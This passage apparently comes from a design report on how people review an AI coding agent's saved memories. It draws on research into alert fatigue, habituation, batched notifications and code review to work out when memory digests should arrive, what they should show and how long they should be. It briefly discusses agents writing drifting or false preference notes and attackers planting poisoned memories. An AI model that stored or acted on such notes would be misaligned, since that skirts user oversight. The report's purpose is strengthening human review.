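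This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people think harder about fewer, larger decisions. Plans may contain more to object to. A user might reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, while hardly anyone has a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder. People may also ask for plans mainly when the work is important, and they would pay more attention then anyway. To test this, a researcher would have to put the same mistake into a plan for some users and into a single prompt for others, then compare how often each group caught it. Anthropic reports no such experiment. The plan figures are a reason to try reviewing memories in a digest, but we can't use them to predict how many bad notes someone would catch in one.

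Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

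For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

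*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the rest it was 67%, too small a difference to be statistically reliable. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more without reading, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These results give builders little reason to expect that a warning in the documentation will make users read the prompts.

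### Why people stop noticing

Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes. A person may have too much to deal with, or may have seen the same alert too often. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes using electronic health records. Habituation is psychologists' term for a weaker response to something repeated. People unconsciously compare a new warning with their memory of earlier ones, and if it looks the same, they rely on that memory and pay less attention to the one on the screen.

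In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation to warnings over three weeks. Each weekday, participants chose three phone apps to install and rank. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted, and about a third of these warnings included a risky one. The researchers counted how often participants cancelled an installation when the warning listed a risky permission, and analysed the results for 102 participants.

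| Design of the warning | Rejected risky apps at the start | Rejected risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Appearance kept changing | 87% | 76% |

Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. A user could therefore start paying less attention to approval prompts even if the agent proposes only a few memories a day and she never sees 50 prompts in one session. Participants' attention partly recovered after at least a day without warnings.

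Nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, so some may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because people who saw changing warnings had no bad experiences either and remained more careful. Still, a developer who approves a bad note at a memory prompt also sees no immediate harm, so she learns that approving is safe.

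Habituation can also spread from one message to similar ones, though this study didn't test that. If a memory prompt has the same box and buttons as the 50 command prompts before it, the user may dismiss it out of habit the first time it appears. Giving memory prompts a different layout is an easy precaution.

People are also more likely to miss something that rarely occurs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when half did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed at least 40% of targets in some experiments where at most one display in ten contained one. People stop looking sooner when they don't expect to find anything, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind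 wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention.

If this applies to memory prompts, users will miss a larger share of bad notes as agents improve and write fewer of them, though the total number missed should still fall. In an invented example, half of 100 notes are bad and the user misses 10% of the bad ones, so 5 get through. If only one note in 100 is bad and she misses 40% of such notes, an average of 0.4 get through. But answering 100 prompts now stops an average of 0.6 bad notes, down from 45.

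A builder could make the user wait a few seconds before the approve button works. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets in visual search, and reports that forced delays haven't removed the effect. Recording people on video didn't remove it either. These experiments involved finding an object in a crowded picture, though, while a memory prompt shows a single sentence and the user only has to think about whether it is true.

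### How memories differ from commands

The prompts people ignore are often hard to understand. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision (some cases involved both). One prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains.

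People report damage but rarely report a prompt that worked, so these counts don't measure how often review fails. Better wording could have helped with the 31 uninformative prompts, but not where users had switched the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent make reversible changes without asking and showing the user the combined result at the end. The agent would still ask before opening sensitive files.

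Missing information should be less of a problem in memory prompts. The developer can read all of the Friday note, a seven-word sentence in plain English, and she knows her own habits. The testers in Anthropic's study had to judge technical commands in a project that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. These differences suggest that people would catch more bad memories than dangerous commands.

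But the danger in a memory is less obvious. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, while the Friday note looks harmless. The prompt shows the developer only the sentence, so she has to imagine what the agent will do with it in later sessions. In the file reports, most users who knew about damage had noticed it immediately. If the agent skips a test three weeks later, the developer has much less to notice and little reason to connect the omission with the prompt she approved.

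People may also reserve their attention for requests that look risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A memory prompt is a request to write, but a friendly sentence about a preference doesn't look like a threat, and it isn't unexpected right after the conversation that produced it.

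The automated check doesn't easily solve this problem. Its 89% figure applies to commands that are destructive or reach outside the user's environment, and a false preference saved to memory is neither kind. Checking such a preference requires knowing what the user wants.

Results were more hopeful in an experiment with plain-language prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The 34 people who decided on each action separately saw 18 requests, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of those 7. While 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

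Participants spent about eight seconds on each request on average, so many of them were probably reading. However, more than a third of the requests should have been refused, the series lasted only a few minutes, and participants had just answered questions about their preferences. These conditions make it easier to pay attention, and a developer whose agent mostly writes accurate notes has none of them at the end of a long week.

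On this evidence, users might stop anywhere from about 5% to 60% of bad notes when asked to approve each memory. That range is too wide to base a design on, so a builder needs to measure the catch rate in the product itself.

### Signs of unread prompts in the logs

Besides the times needed to estimate a prompt's burden on the user, the program should record her answer, the length of the note, and how many approval prompts of any kind she had already answered in that session. None of these measures alone is strong evidence of whether she read the prompt.

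| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Close to 100% over many prompts | The notes are good |
| Decision time | Too short to read the note | The note is very short, or she saw it coming |
| Trend over a session | Later answers are faster and rejections rarer | Practice, or easier notes later on |

How much an approval rate reveals depends on the number of prompts. Suppose 5 notes in 100 are bad, and a careful user rejects 4 of those and 1 good note by mistake. Her approval rate is 95%. Over 20 prompts, she has a 36% chance of approving everything (0.95 to the power of 20), so approving all 20 is very weak evidence that a user isn't reading them. Over 100 prompts the chance falls to 0.6%, so approving all 100 is a good reason to check whether the user is reading them. Edits are worth counting separately, because hardly anyone corrects a note without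 reading it.

Decision time can reveal a problem sooner. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022), Wang, Goh and colleagues analysed 66,049 hospital alerts reminding doctors to check whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the alerts. They dismissed 72.5% within three seconds and 13.2% within one second, which is hardly enough time to read anything. The average response took 5.90 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert and 2.43 seconds the 60th time. Interns and senior specialists showed similar patterns.

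Some of those quick dismissals may have been reasonable, since the same alert came back whenever a doctor reopened the patient's record. Each memory prompt contains a new sentence, so a very quick answer is more likely to mean the user didn't read it. At four words a second, a 32-word note takes eight seconds to read. Someone who reads twice as fast needs four, so the program could flag any approval of that note made in under four seconds. For the seven-word Friday note, the same rule sets a limit of less than a second, which catches only the most automatic clicks. A long decision time doesn't prove that the user read the note, because they may have been away from the screen.

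Wang and colleagues also calculated how strong each doctor's habit of dismissing alerts had become, using a formula that a builder can apply to approvals:

new habit strength = old habit strength + α × (latest action − old habit strength)

The latest action counts as 1 if the person gave the usual response, here approval, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α is small, such as 0.05. Starting from zero, habit strength reaches about 0.51 after 14 approvals in a row and 0.95 after 60. One rejection then lowers it only to about 0.91. In the hospital, doctors with a stronger habit were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do so quickly. A user whose agent writes only good notes would also score highly, so habit strength is useful mainly alongside decision times.

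To see how behavior changes over a session, the builder should compare early and late prompts within the same sessions. Otherwise the early prompts come from everyone and the late ones only from people who had long sessions, a problem that also makes Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% hard to interpret. The builder should measure time per word, in case later notes are shorter. The analysis should also include users who switch the prompts off, because leaving them out would make the design look better than it is.

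Asking users isn't enough to establish whether they read the prompts they approve. In Yan's experiment, people reported a high level of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

A builder can measure directly how many bad notes users catch by occasionally showing them a planted one. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The program must discard the planted note whatever the user answers, and tell her immediately that it was a test, so she doesn't think the agent has learned something false about her.

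Planted items can also improve attention. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and showed students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts that weren't planted, with almost no extra false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from students expecting more targets, and it didn't extend well to targets that looked different. A planted note should therefore resemble a real mistake, such as a one-off exception recorded as a habit. A note that asks the agent to send passwords to a stranger would train users to look for the wrong thing.

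Frequent tests make people more alert, so the catch rate they produce holds only while the tests continue. A builder can measure ordinary attention by planting notes rarely and combining the results from many users. If users catch 7 of 50 planted notes, the catch rate is 14%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 200 notes and the same catch rate, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Planting one note for each of 200 users would be enough, and checking it would take each user less than half a minute.

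## Deciding when a digest should arrive

If users approve prompts without reading them, a builder can show the agent's memories together in a digest, but then has to decide when it should appear. None of the trials described here involved agent memories. The closest ones delivered phone notifications in batches or asked people to check their email less often.

### How often to deliver a batch

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues ran the main field trial, published as *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). They recruited smartphone owners in India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, and analysed data from 237 of them. Participants installed an Android app that could hold back notifications. After a week with no changes, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four arrangements for two weeks: notifications as usual,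 a batch every hour, a batch at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, or no notifications at all. Participants answered questions about their day every evening.

The table compares each of the other three groups with the people who got notifications as usual. It uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. Bold figures are statistically significant.

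| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | **−0.48** | **−0.43** | **−0.74** |
| Inattention | **−0.65** | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Stress, weekly questionnaire | **−0.56** | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Productivity, weekly questionnaire | **0.58** | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Productivity, daily question | **0.52** | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Anxiety, weekly questionnaire | 0.17 | 0.19 | **0.56** |
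| Fear of missing notifications | **0.68** | 0.40 | **0.53** |
| Phone unlocks | **−0.60** | −0.15 | −0.30 |

Three batches a day helped with most of these outcomes. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.58 means the average person in that group felt more productive than about 72% of people with ordinary notifications. They also worried more about missing something.

The paper's abstract is inconsistent about productivity. One sentence describes the people with three batches as more productive, and the next lists "lower productivity" among their results. The data show that it was higher. On the daily question, which ran from 1 to 7, they averaged 4.94, compared with 4.37 for people with ordinary notifications. On the weekly questionnaire, which ran from 1 to 5, the averages were 3.97 and 3.45. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a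 summary by one of the researchers, also describes them as more productive. The text of the paper's results has a similar error, calling their stress "greater" although the averages show that it was lower.

Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other significant effect. They are just as predictable as batches at three set times, so the three batches probably worked more because there were fewer deliveries than because their timing was predictable. The researchers suspected that unpredictable alerts were the problem because they keep people checking, as a slot machine does.

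A rough calculation for memory notes supports the same conclusion. Suppose an agent writes ten notes at random times over an eight-hour day, and each interruption adds 5 seconds of overhead for the user, the starting value estimated earlier. Ten separate prompts would add 50 seconds. Hourly digests would reduce that only to about 30 seconds, because about six of the eight hours would contain at least one note. Three digests a day would add 15 seconds, and one would add 5.

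These savings come to less than a minute a day, and even that is probably an overestimate, because a digest takes longer to read than a single note and people resume work more slowly after longer interruptions. A digest also doesn't reduce the time spent reading and deciding. A developer who runs ordered lists of commands by hand will probably benefit more from having fewer chances to lose her place than from the time saved.

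Everything in the trial's table is self-reported except the phone unlocks, which the app recorded. All participants came from one recruitment pool in one country, and 81% were men. Another 96 people dropped out after the first survey, and 108 answered too few of the daily surveys to count, so the analysis leaves out almost half of those who signed up. People in the batched groups were about as likely to finish as the others, so the dropouts are less likely to have caused the result.

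Fitz and colleagues also tested 28 outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two would look significant by chance even if batching had no effect. The four groups differed significantly on 12, far more than chance would produce, but any one of those 12 differences could still be a false positive.

Participants could open any app between batches and read whatever was waiting, so the trial tested the timing of alerts. It doesn't show how people would react if they couldn't get at their messages. A builder can give users the same freedom by scheduling only the alert and letting them see the list of pending notes at any time, which Hermes allows with `/memory pending`.

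### Other trials of batching and silence

The results for email are weaker. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2015), 124 adults, about two-thirds of them students, spent one week checking email as often as they could and another limiting themselves to three checks a day. On a scale from 0 to 4, average daily stress was 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the other, a difference of only 0.09 points (d = −0.37). When participants looked back on each week as a whole, they rated both as equally stressful.

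Participants didn't feel more productive in the limited week either, although *Stop Checking Email So Often*, an opinion article about the study, says they reported handling roughly the same amount of email in about 20% less time. Kushlev and Dunn had advertised for people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email, so others might benefit less. They warned that the effect on stress could have arisen by chance because they ran many tests.

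*Email Duration, Batching and Self-interruption* (Mark, Iqbal and colleagues, 2016) tracked 40 employees in a corporate research division for about 12 workdays, logging their computer use and measuring stress with heart-rate monitors. Eleven of them did most of their email in two or three sittings a day, and there was no evidence that they were less stressed. On days with a lot of email, they rated their productivity higher than people who mixed batching with constant checking. People who mostly checked email on their own initiative also felt more productive on such days than people who waited for alerts. The employees chose their own habits, so the habits may not have caused these differences.

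In a workplace trial, batching email helped for a while. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) studied a Dutch financial company that asked four teams to check email at most three times a day for a month, while three other teams carried on as usual. At the end of the month, the batching teams were less emotionally exhausted, mainly those who received at least 25 emails a day. Two weeks later, the change in exhaustion since the start no longer differed reliably between the groups. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the company assigned whole teams by location and only 53 people completed the survey at the end of the month.

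Batching can also be stressful for some people. *Email Makes You Sweat* (Akbar, Bayraktaroglu and colleagues, 2019) used a heat-sensing camera to measure stress in 63 people as they wrote an essay and answered eight emails in a laboratory. When the emails arrived together, people who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, were more stressed than people who scored low. The batch arrived ten minutes into the 50-minute writing task, and the program switched to the email page if the person had not started replying within five minutes. A memory digest that opens by itself in the middle of a task would interrupt the user in a similar way.

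Turning off all alerts has had mixed results. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2017) asked 30 volunteers to spend 24 hours without notifications on any device. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their productivity at 3.9, compared with 3.4 on an ordinary day, and their worry about missing notifications at 2.9, compared with 1.8. Twelve said they checked their devices more often than usual.

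*Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), a larger, longer and preregistered trial, randomly assigned people to turn off notifications for a week and analysed 205 participants. Turning them off had no effect on how often people checked their phones, how long they used them, how distracted they felt or how productive they felt, but it made them more afraid of missing out. This contradicts the productivity gain in the one-day study but agrees well with the results for the group in the Indian trial that received no notifications. It doesn't test the Indian trial's main result, because nobody in *Beyond the Buzz* received notifications in batches.

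Some of these problems shouldn't arise when people review an agent's memories in batches. People without notifications worried about friends and bosses who expected an answer, and clients were the most common reason the Dutch employees gave for breaking the three-check rule. Nobody is waiting for the developer to approve a note about her tests. But batching helped the Dutch employees most when they had a lot of email, and an agent may write only a handful of notes a day, in which case batching would bring the user little relief.

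These trials support delivering a digest at most a few times a day. None of them measured whether people made better decisions about the items in a batch, so they can't show whether a digest's readers would reject the Friday note.

### Four ways to time an interruption

In the late 1990s, Daniel McFarlane sorted the ways of timing an interruption into four methods: immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled. Anderson, Hübener and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, explain them in terms that fit memory review well:

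- With an **immediate** interruption, the user stops and deals with it at once. The command-line prompt in Hermes works this way.
- With a **negotiated** interruption, the user knows that something is waiting and decides when to turn to it. Augment Code's "1 Pending Memory" button is an example.
- With a **mediated** interruption, another person or a program chooses the moment. Iqbal (2010) described a system called Oasis that detects breaks in a user's work as it happens and delivers notifications then.
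- With a **scheduled** interruption, the user deals with it at a set time or at regular intervals, as with a digest at five o'clock every day.

McFarlane (1999) noted that nobody had yet compared the four methods directly. His experiment with 36 people, reported in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1998), pointed to trade-offs between them. A builder can combine the methods. For example, a program can announce a digest at a fixed time and let the user open it when she likes, which makes the announcement scheduled and the review negotiated.

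Waiting for a good moment has an obvious weakness, which is that the moment may never come. Bounded deferral solves this by setting a limit. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, define it as holding back an alert for a limited time if the user is busy when it arrives. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, describe the trade as less disruption in return for a delay of limited length. As a rule:

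delivery time = the user's first free moment, or arrival time + limit, whichever comes first

If a note arrives at 2:10 pm with a four-hour limit, and the user pauses at 3 pm, the program shows it at 3 pm. If she works without a break, it appears at 6:10 pm.

*A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) describes a related method that LinkedIn has used for its less urgent notifications. The company queued them and decided every four hours whether to send one. Each notification had its own window, from a few hours to a few days. LinkedIn first dropped the notifications that users seemed unlikely to open. That step is harder for a memory program to copy, because whenever it leaves a note out of the digest, it also has to decide whether the agent may use that note.

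The most useful deadline for reviewing a memory is the agent's first use of it, rather than a fixed number of hours. In Hermes on the command line, that deadline is the next launch, which might be ten minutes or three days away. No digest can arrive early enough for an agent that searches its memory while it works, so the builder has to stage those writes.

### End of session, end of day or start of the next session

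There are three obvious moments for a digest. Each is good in some ways and poor in others.

| Moment | Is the user there? | Does she remember the context? | Is the review in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of session | Often, but she may simply close the window | Yes | Yes, if notes load only at the start of a session and no other session starts first |
| End of day | Only if she is still working | Mostly, though the morning may have faded | Only for notes that no later session has loaded |
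| Start of next session | Yes, unless a script or schedule starts it | Depends on the gap since the last session | Yes, if the digest comes before the notes load |

A digest could arrive at the end of a session, when the developer has finished repairing the checkout page and still remembers why she skipped the tests. She is no longer under pressure, though she may be tired and eager to leave. The main difficulty is that the program often can't detect when a session is over. An exit command is a clear signal, but many people just close the window, and a Telegram chat can go on for weeks. A builder could treat a period without activity, say 15 minutes, as the end. The user may have left her desk by then, so the program should quietly leave the digest for her to read later. In Hermes, the background review can also add notes after the user has seen the digest.

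**An end-of-day digest** arrives at a fixed hour, so it is predictable and adds the least overhead. It suits people who work with an agent in many short sessions and would otherwise get a list after each one. But suppose a developer starts sessions at 9, 11, 1, 3 and 5 o'clock and gets her digest at 6. If the agent writes a bad note in the first session and writes are live, all four later sessions load it before she sees it. If writes are staged, those four sessions run without any of the good notes from the morning, and she has to repeat herself. A digest at a fixed hour can also interrupt her work. On the Friday of the broken checkout page, a 4:30 digest would have arrived in the middle of the repair.

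At the start of the next session, the user is at the keyboard and has a last chance to review a note before it loads. In Hermes, the digest has to arrive before the program builds its prompt. Otherwise, a live note will already have loaded, and a staged note that the user approves will have to wait for another session.

However, she has opened the program because she wants something done. If a list blocks her way, she may approve everything to get past it, and she may also forget the request she was about to type. The program could let her send the request first and offer the digest while the agent works, if it keeps the unreviewed notes out of that session. Some users will dislike this too, since the people Pu and colleagues interviewed didn't want anything to pop up while they waited.

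By the start of the next session, the user may have forgotten the conversation. The delay may help the developer judge the Friday note, but it makes other notes harder to judge. If the agent wrote "use the second database for reports", she may no longer know which database she meant, or whether she meant it only for that afternoon. The experiments on interruptions covered seconds and minutes, so they don't show how quickly people forget such details over a weekend.

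If a script launches the agent at 3 am, nobody is there to read a digest, and the session will load every live note, reviewed or not. A builder who relies on reviews at the start of a session should therefore stage writes, so that unattended runs use only approved notes.

For most products with staged writes, bounded deferral gives a sensible order:

1. The program stages each note and adds it to a list that the user can open at any time.
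2. When the session ends, or seems to have ended, it offers the digest without opening it.
3. If the user doesn't open the digest, the program offers it again at the start of the next session, before loading any notes.
4. If she skips it again, the session starts without the unreviewed notes.

Under this scheme, the developer sees the Friday note when she finishes work and, if she is in a hurry, again on Monday. Someone who starts a dozen sessions a day would see too many offers, so the program should limit them to about three a day. That number comes from a trial of phone notifications and is only a starting point. Users should be able to choose a fixed time instead. Fitz and colleagues thought the strict settings in their trial, which participants couldn't change, may have added to the anxiety of people who got no notifications.

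A builder can compare delivery times by randomly assigning users to them. The most useful figure is the share of notes that users review before the agent first has access to them. Suppose an agent with live writes stores 200 notes. If users review 120 before the next session loads them, 50 afterwards and 30 never, the share is 60%. Planted notes would show whether people also read more carefully at one time than at another. The analysis has to count planted notes in unopened digests as misses, or a design that only the most careful users open would appear to have an excellent catch rate.

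### When nobody opens the digest

Some digests will stay unopened. Mark and colleagues cite earlier research in which 32% of emails remained unread. That figure covers every kind of email, so a builder can't use it to predict how many people would ignore a list about their own agent, but should still expect the share to be well above zero. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that only about a quarter of email alerts led people to switch to their email program at once. The rest mostly kept people aware of what had arrived.

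The habit of checking email in batches can also fade. In the Dutch company, employees rated how well they kept to three email checks a day at 3.38 out of 7 in the first weekly survey and 3.06 after the month was over. When the trial ended, 53% said they had continued to batch their email. One participant thought the challenge would not have caught on as well without the weekly survey emails, which served as reminders.

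Reminders can also interrupt people, however. In a year-long study of 295 people who used an app to postpone notifications, Weber (2018) pointed out that a postponed notification may interrupt its recipient again when it returns. One reminder at the start of the next session seems reasonable. Repeating it every hour would bring back the interruptions that the digest was meant to remove, and users would soon stop noticing the reminders. For the same reason, the program shouldn't send a digest when there is nothing to review.

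After the reminder, the program needs a default. For staged writes, it can leave the notes out or treat silence as approval and let them in. The better choice depends on how many of the notes are bad and how much each kind of mistake costs. If p is the share of unreviewed notes that are bad, leaving them all out is better when

cost of a bad note that gets in ÷ cost of a good note that stays out > (1 − p) ÷ p

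With 5 bad notes in 100, the right-hand side is 19. Suppose the developer loses 10 seconds a session for each missing good note because she has to repeat an instruction. Leaving the notes out is then better if a bad note wastes more than 190 seconds of her time a session on average, or a little over three minutes. If only 1 note in 100 is bad, the threshold rises to 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. The Friday note could easily exceed either threshold if it leads to one broken release reaching customers, but many bad notes do little harm, so a builder has to measure the average.

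Until a builder has those measurements, a staged note should stay out of memory if the user doesn't respond. She turned on approval because she wanted to decide what the agent remembers, and letting notes in after a week of silence would give her something close to live writes without telling her. An attacker who planted a note would also only have to wait for it to be saved. A missing note is usually easier to notice than a false one, because the agent asks for something it should already know, and the user can tell it again.

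The exception is a write that corrects an earlier mistake. If the Friday note is already in the agent's memory and the developer says on Monday, "Always run the tests," holding the correction for the digest leaves the false note active until she opens it. When a user explicitly asks the agent to remove or correct a note, she has already made the decision, so the program should confirm the exact change with her immediately.

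A list of 80 old, unreviewed notes is unpleasant to open, and the user will have forgotten where most of them came from. The builder can archive staged notes after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and keep them searchable in case the user missed one. If a remark reflects a lasting preference, the user will probably repeat it, and the agent can propose the note again.

With live writes, every note stays in memory if the user never opens the digest. A builder can instead give each unreviewed note a trial period of, say, ten sessions, after which the program stops loading it unless the user has approved it. This caps the exposure window, but the agent will lose some good notes it was already using, so the digest should show when each note will expire.

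A user who skips several digests in a row is unlikely to start reading them because of another reminder. After three skipped digests, the program could ask her once whether she wants to keep the reviews, switch to live writes with a notice, or turn off automatic memory. If she doesn't answer, her notes should remain staged.

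## Deciding what a digest should show and how long it should be

A well-timed digest still has to help the developer see what is wrong with the Friday note. An approval prompt shows her one sentence, while a digest can also show the agent's other notes and the conversation the sentence came from. But everything the builder adds makes the digest take longer to read.

### Judging notes side by side

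People can judge the same options differently depending on whether they see them together or one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people imagined hiring a programmer to work in a special language called KY. One candidate had more experience, and the other had better grades on a 5-point scale. Some people saw both candidates and others saw only one, and everyone named the salary they would pay.

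| | 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from people who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Average offer from people who saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Most people know that 4.9 out of 5 is a good average, but they can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot for one person to have written until they see someone who has written 10. Hsee and colleagues concluded that qualities that are hard to judge in isolation count for more when people can compare options.

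It is hard to judge how broadly a memory will apply when it is read alone. "User prefers to deploy without running tests" sounds like a fair description of what the developer did on Friday afternoon. If the next line in the digest is "Run the checkout tests after every change to payment code", the developer can see that both are standing rules and that the agent can't follow both.

The experiment shows that comparison changes people's judgements, but not that it improves them, because neither salary was correct. A vague note might look acceptable only because the one above it is worse. Hsee and colleagues also note that people who see options one at a time may compare each with those they remember, so a series of prompts allows some comparison too.

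A list also makes duplicates visible. Two notes recording the same database name do little harm by themselves, but in a store as small as Hermes's, the second may take the space of something useful.

Drift is harder to spot because it happens over several entries. Suppose an agent writes "user skipped the tests for an urgent fix", later "user is comfortable skipping tests when time is short", and finally "user prefers to deploy without running tests". Each note differs only slightly from the one before, and a user might approve all three as they came up. If she sees them in a list, she can see that the last note no longer mentions the urgency that was the original reason for skipping tests.

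Some evidence suggests that agents build on their own notes in this way. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their data. On average, 63% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages from that conversation. The figure rose to 84% when the researchers also counted words from earlier memories, which they took as a sign that old memories may influence new ones. The rise is only a hint, because a longer text also contains more matching words by chance.

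Some harmful memories look harmless singly and show only in combination, as Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison*.

A digest that lists only new notes would miss many of these problems, because a new note may contradict one that has been in the store for months. The program should search the whole store for related entries and show them next to the new ones.

### How long the list can be

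None of the studies described here measured how the catch rate changes with the length of a memory digest. The nearest evidence comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes, and from medical screening.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line in changes longer than 200 lines, and the article recommends an absolute maximum of 400 lines and an hour. The company that sold the review software did the analysis. Nobody knew how many defects there were to find, so the longer changes may have contained fewer per line. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) found very little numerical guidance apart from this and Google's rule of thumb that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many.

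In the experiment reported in *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) controlled the number of defects. They asked 106 developers to review five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They hid one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would find it when its file came first, about 26% would find it when its file came last. Position made no difference for the other defect.

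Rahman, Codabux and Roy analysed 330,343 sets of code changes on GitHub in *Does Order Matter?* (2026). Each additional file in a set reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from five files to ten lowers the odds by about 37%. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer may read a good file carefully and have nothing to add.

Smaller sets weren't always better, though. More than 60% of the files in sets of two or three later needed a bug fix, compared with 35.1% in sets of ten and over 59% in sets of more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small sets give reviewers too little context, but they warn against treating ten as the ideal number. The finding is only a correlation, and a file of code is much longer than a memory.

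Research on sustained attention suggests a much later limit. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount early experiments in which air force observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and began missing more of them after about 30 minutes. But in their own study of 360 experts reading the X-rays of over a million women, the share of cancers the experts found stayed the same over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In another large study, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, the estimated share of cancers found fell from 88.7% at the 10th case to 87.7% at the 60th.

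These were trained specialists who chose their own breaks, and a missed cancer has grave consequences. A developer with a list of notes will lose patience sooner, but a digest that takes a few minutes is unlikely to exhaust anyone's concentration. The practical limits are how long she is willing to spend on it and how many notes she can compare.

A reviewer needs an estimated 8 to 17 seconds to read and judge one note, or 13 to 22 if it comes with a 20-word quotation from the conversation. To find every contradiction, she would also have to compare each note with every other, which means n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n notes.

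| Notes in the digest | Time to read and decide | Pairs of notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–2 min | 10 |
| 10 | 2–4 min | 45 |
| 20 | 4–7 min | 190 |
| 40 | 9–15 min | 780 |

Ten notes is a defensible maximum for a digest because it keeps the review under four minutes, and doubling the length would quadruple the number of pairs of notes. Ten is a cautious starting value, since no study found that attention fails after ten notes. With at most three digests a day, the user could still review up to 30 notes daily.

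Grouping notes by topic makes a long list easier to review because the reviewer can compare notes within each group. Twenty notes make 190 possible pairs, but four groups of five contain only 40. Reviewers may pay less attention to the last items, so the program should put the group with the riskiest notes first instead of sorting by date. Any notes beyond the tenth can wait for the next digest.

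### What each entry needs

The entry should show the exact text that the agent will load, because a summary could leave out the word that makes the note wrong. A developer who sees only "Testing preference updated" can't tell what the new preference is.

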